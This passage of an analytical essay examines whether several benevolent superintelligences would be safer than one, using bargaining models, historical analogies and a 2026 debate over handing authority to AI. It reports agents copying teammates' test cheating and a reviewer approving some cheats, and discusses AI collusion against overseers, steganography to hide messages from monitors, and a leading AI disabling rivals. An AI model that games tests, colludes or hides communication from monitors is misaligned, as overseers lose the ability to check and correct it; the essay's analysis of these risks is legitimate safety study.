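Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow its teammates and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so training or ability may be able to prevent this kind of influence. Vaid notes, however, that in another study an earlier Claude model was more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. The cheating also stopped when the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 cheated.

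All these tasks involved programming, and the only harm was a bad program. The experiments still show that a developer could test an AI alone, find it well behaved, and miss what it would do among other AIs. Two benevolent AIs might influence each other in the same way. If one began to alter people's brains without their consent and faced no consequences, the other might conclude that this was acceptable. That would remove a reason for war between them, but it would be bad for the people who wanted to refuse.

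### When AIs cooperate against people's wishes

Two AIs that can make binding promises and check each other's code can avoid a war, but they can also collude by agreeing to something that people would never accept. In the earlier bargaining example, A and B both preferred a 60–40 division of humanity to war, but the people whose brains B would alter might call that deal collusion.

Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion could also undermine plans to make AI safer. Several of these plans rely on one AI to check another's work, which fails if the two cooperate to deceive the people in charge. The researchers also list steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, as one way AIs might collude undetected.

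In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats by agents running on the same model as itself. This is mildly encouraging, but the reviewer had nothing to gain from letting the cheats pass. Two superintelligences that both wanted a world people would reject would have a much stronger reason to cover for each other.

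## Whether one benevolent superintelligence would be safer than several

The surest way to prevent a war between benevolent superintelligences is never to have more than one. Whether people should want only one depends on how much they would suffer in such a war and on what a single AI might do with nobody to stop it.

### What people would suffer

Two AIs that both value people would try not to hurt them, so they would rather corrupt each other's software than bomb each other's data centres. But people would probably depend on these AIs for electricity, food and medicine. An attack that shut down an AI running a thousand hospitals would kill patients even if it damaged no buildings. An AI could also exploit its rival's concern for people by keeping its own hardware underneath hospitals.

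If neither side could win, the harm might go on for years. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long, indecisive fighting between AIs, even if many of the AIs were on humanity's side.

The AIs would also be fighting over people. In the dispute over how humanity should live, each person whose brain B alters is a gain for B and a loss for A, the AI that preserves people's choices. If the change is permanent, B has a reason to alter as many people as it can before A stops it, and A has a reason to move people out of B's reach. Some would refuse to go because they wanted the change, and A would have to decide whether they had really chosen it or B had talked them into it.

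A rival can also push an AI into using a method too early, which may hurt people even if no war follows. Suppose an AI has a permanent treatment for unhappiness that has a 70% chance of working now and would have a 95% chance after a year of tests and improvements. Success is worth 10 to the AI and failure 0, so using the treatment now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9.5. With no rival, the AI waits. But suppose there is a probability r that a rival takes over during the year and imposes its own method, which the first AI values at 4. Waiting is then worth 9.5(1 − r) + 4r, which is less than 7 if r is above about 45%. In that case the AI treats everyone immediately, and people face a 30% risk of failure instead of 5%.

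Governments that race to build superintelligence face a similar temptation to rush. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would take time and money away from safety research, and that the least cautious competitor might determine the outcome. Superintelligences would presumably make fewer errors than governments, but the AI in the example rushes because rushing is the better choice by its own standards, not because it has made an error.

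### The case for one

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve. It could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and prevent a destructive scramble to colonise space. It would also have no reason to rush a treatment into use to forestall a rival.

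If Turchin and Denkenberger are right that people would probably be fine under either of their two example AIs alone, adding the second would bring people little benefit and create a risk of war.

A singleton doesn't have to be a single machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a civilisation whose members all hold the same basic values. Two AIs that merged their goals would count, and so might two that enforced one code of conduct on each other. People could therefore want both a singleton and many AIs, provided that no dispute among the AIs could turn into a war.

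However, a bad singleton would be bad for everyone, because, as Bostrom puts it, "all the eggs are in one basket." A badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration or copy what works elsewhere, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to compete with it, take in its people or show it a better way. If a lone AI mistook pleasure for happiness and put everyone into permanent euphoria, nobody would be left to object. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution, but an AI would do this only if it had some doubt about its own method.

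Hibbard calls the choice between one superintelligence and many a real dilemma. He worries especially about the people in control of a single system, because he thinks its absolute power over humanity would tempt them to abuse it. The AI he proposes adds up how much each person values an outcome and gives everyone's values equal weight. Its owners could instead weight people by the number of shares they hold, or count only one person, in which case the AI would still aim at human happiness, but only that person's. Hibbard also cites research suggesting that powerful people make less effort to learn about others and rely more on stereotypes.

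He also doubts that anyone could enforce a limit of one. If competing companies and nations fail to agree on a single, carefully designed system, each may build its own, and those barely able to do so may cut corners on ethics.

### What a second AI is worth

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive with some powerful advocates than if everything depended on one AI with a 10% chance of sharing their values. Even if most of the AIs are hostile, people might have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do.

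This argument is much weaker when each AI is likely to be good. Suppose that there are two AIs instead of one, that one good AI is enough to protect people, and that a war would be as bad for them as having no good AI at all. The second AI is then worth having only if the risk of war is below a certain limit:

| Chance that any one AI is good for people | Chance that at least one of two is | Highest risk of war worth accepting |
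|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 47% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

Turchin and Denkenberger's example belongs in the bottom row because they assume that either AI would be fine alone. For someone who doubts that an "invasive happiness" AI would be fine, the example belongs in a higher row.

The table also assumes that the two AIs' chances of being good are independent. AIs that learned from the same writing, or whose designers used the same methods, might well misunderstand happiness in the same way. If they always made the same mistakes, a second AI would offer no protection, so no risk of war would be worth accepting. And if only one AI were good, it might protect only the people it controlled. But some wars would be much less bad for people than permanent rule by a bad AI, and that would make a higher risk acceptable.

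### Whether the first AI would allow a second

People might want several superintelligences and still end up with one, because the first could destroy the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* is how long after the leader the second AI begins its takeoff.
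- *Attack time* is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long it needs to plan and put in place a defence.

In the model, an attack permanently disables any AI that has not finished its defence. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second AI starts later, by the lag time, and is safe once its own takeoff time and defence time have passed. Both AIs have the same takeoff time, so the leader wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag time plus the defence time.

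Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that about seven days might separate one successful project from the next. If the second project then needs three days to prepare a defence, the first has less than ten days to get ready to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let these times vary at random. With an average lag between projects of 60, an average attack time of 6 and an average defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

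In this simple model, the leader always attacks. In later versions, it weighs the likely results first. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving its rival alone is worth 40, and a failed attack is worth 20. Attacking is then better if the chance of victory is above 25%. If the leader thinks highly of its rival's method, leaving it alone might be worth 90 and a failed attack 70, and attacking would be better only if the chance of victory were above 67%. Benevolent AIs that see some good in each other are therefore less likely to attack than the power-seeking AIs in the paper.

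Having more rivals also discourages attacks. An AI with an independent 90% chance of beating each rival has a 59% chance of beating all five and a 35% chance of beating all ten. The leader will also be more cautious if it isn't sure it is ahead, because another AI may strike first while it is preparing an attack instead of a defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities and about who is ahead. This seems to contradict Fearon's explanation of war, in which private information about strength can prevent a deal, but their main models leave out bargaining. They doubt that a deal would hold, since the leader could take whatever the weaker AI conceded and then attack anyway. If AIs can make a deal that holds, uncertainty about each other's strength could cause war by preventing one.

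### Deals over people's heads

AIs that can make lasting deals with each other might not need to consult anyone else. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of fourteen powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and they invited no African rulers. They promised to care for the "moral and material well-being" of the people whose land they were claiming. The agreement helped keep the peace among Europeans for decades while they went on conquering Africa.

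The wars of the Reformation, which Turchin and Denkenberger compare to a war between friendly AIs, led to a similar deal. Under the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, each German prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could emigrate. A 60–40 division of humanity between A and B would resemble this, except that B might not allow emigration.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about a world of many AIs. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge argued that kindness and fairness evolved because they help agents cooperate, and that they could emerge among AIs too. The conditions for this include roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who has cheated. A single superintelligence would have no equals to keep it in check. But people would have far less power than any superintelligence, so these conditions might lead the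 AIs to treat each other well without helping people.

A benevolent AI has a reason to care what happens to people who can't bargain for themselves. If A took part in the negotiations, it would represent people who want to keep their brains as they are. Two brain-altering AIs with slightly different plans could reach a deal more easily, but neither would represent those people. For people who want to keep their brains unaltered, whether any AI gives people a say matters more than how many AIs there are.

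### Leaving the decision to people

Designers could try to remove the quarrel by building AIs that let people decide how they will live. In the first example, the brain-altering AI gave the three peaceful worlds 100, 60 and 30, and the choice-preserving AI gave them 0, 80 and 100. Now suppose that each AI takes 110 points off any world that people did not choose. If people choose the middle world, where only those who ask have their brains altered, the scores are:

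| | Every brain altered | Only those who ask | No brain altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain-altering AI** | −10 | 60 | −80 |
| **Choice-preserving AI** | −110 | 80 | −10 |

Both AIs now want whichever world people choose. The deduction has to be larger than anything an AI could gain by overriding that choice. If the deduction were only 50 points and people chose to have every brain altered, the choice-preserving AI would still get 50 points from altering nobody and 0 from obeying, so it would resist.

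The deduction also works when an AI is sure that people are wrong. An AI that deferred only because people might know better would stop deferring once it was confident that they didn't.

But each AI still has a favourite outcome. The brain-altering AI gets 100 if people choose its plan and 60 if they choose the middle world, so it has a reason to persuade them. Two superintelligences could end up campaigning for people's votes instead of fighting a war over their brains, and both would probably be extremely persuasive.

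The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a character for AIs that would limit this. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that a superintelligence should be humble, cautious and multilateral. It would take seriously the chance that others are right, test its plans in small steps, and seek the approval of people and other AIs before acting. It could argue for its view but would not manipulate anyone. He objects that standard consequentialist ethics makes everyone "a decider for the world", a worry similar to the unilateralist's curse.

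Schwitzgebel compares such an AI to a philosophy professor who could out-argue a student about Kant but admits that the student may be right. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees. If there were two superintelligences, each would have a real equal who might disagree with it.

He also describes a Daoist superintelligence that leaves people alone, as a nature lover leaves wild animals alone. A reader, Jared Harris, replied that this attitude could turn into preserving "natural beauty" against people's wishes, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

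A public dispute began in November 2026 over how much people should leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it is irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

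Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed an Axios report on AI and free will, saying it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by the report. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

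Amodei's distinction between government and tasks would settle some disputes between benevolent AIs. Deciding whether to alter everyone's brain is plainly government, while curing a painful disease looks like a task. A treatment that relieved chronic pain by making people more content with everything would be harder to classify. If one AI considered it a task and the other government, they would disagree about whether they had to ask permission.

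### Which people decide

Deference can make matters worse if the AIs answer to different people. Suppose that one country votes to have every brain in the world altered and another votes to have none altered, and that each AI takes 110 points off any world its own country did not choose. The middle world is then worth −50 to the brain-altering AI and −30 to the choice-preserving one. As in the original example, each AI has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 20 points by fighting. War is now worth −10 to the brain-altering AI and −25 to the choice-preserving one, so both prefer war to the compromise, whereas before they both preferred the compromise.

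They would do even better by tossing a coin, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. The countries could also agree on the middle world themselves, leaving the AIs nothing to fight about, but then people would have to solve the bargaining problem that the AIs could not. If each country's vote concerned only its own citizens, both AIs could obey without interfering with each other.

Even AIs that answer to the same people could disagree about what those people have decided. One might act on a majority vote while another waits for near-unanimity. They might also disagree about whether to count the votes of people whose brains one of them has already altered. And they would need to know in advance who could authorise an emergency response if, for example, a plague spread too fast for a vote.

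To avoid such disputes, designers would have to name one human body whose decisions both AIs accept, and give it clear procedures. That body would make the decisions at the highest level, so the world would have a singleton with people at the top. Whoever controlled that body would face the temptation that worried Hibbard. As a remedy, he proposes legally treating the people who design and manage powerful AI as agents of all humanity, and making them work in public.
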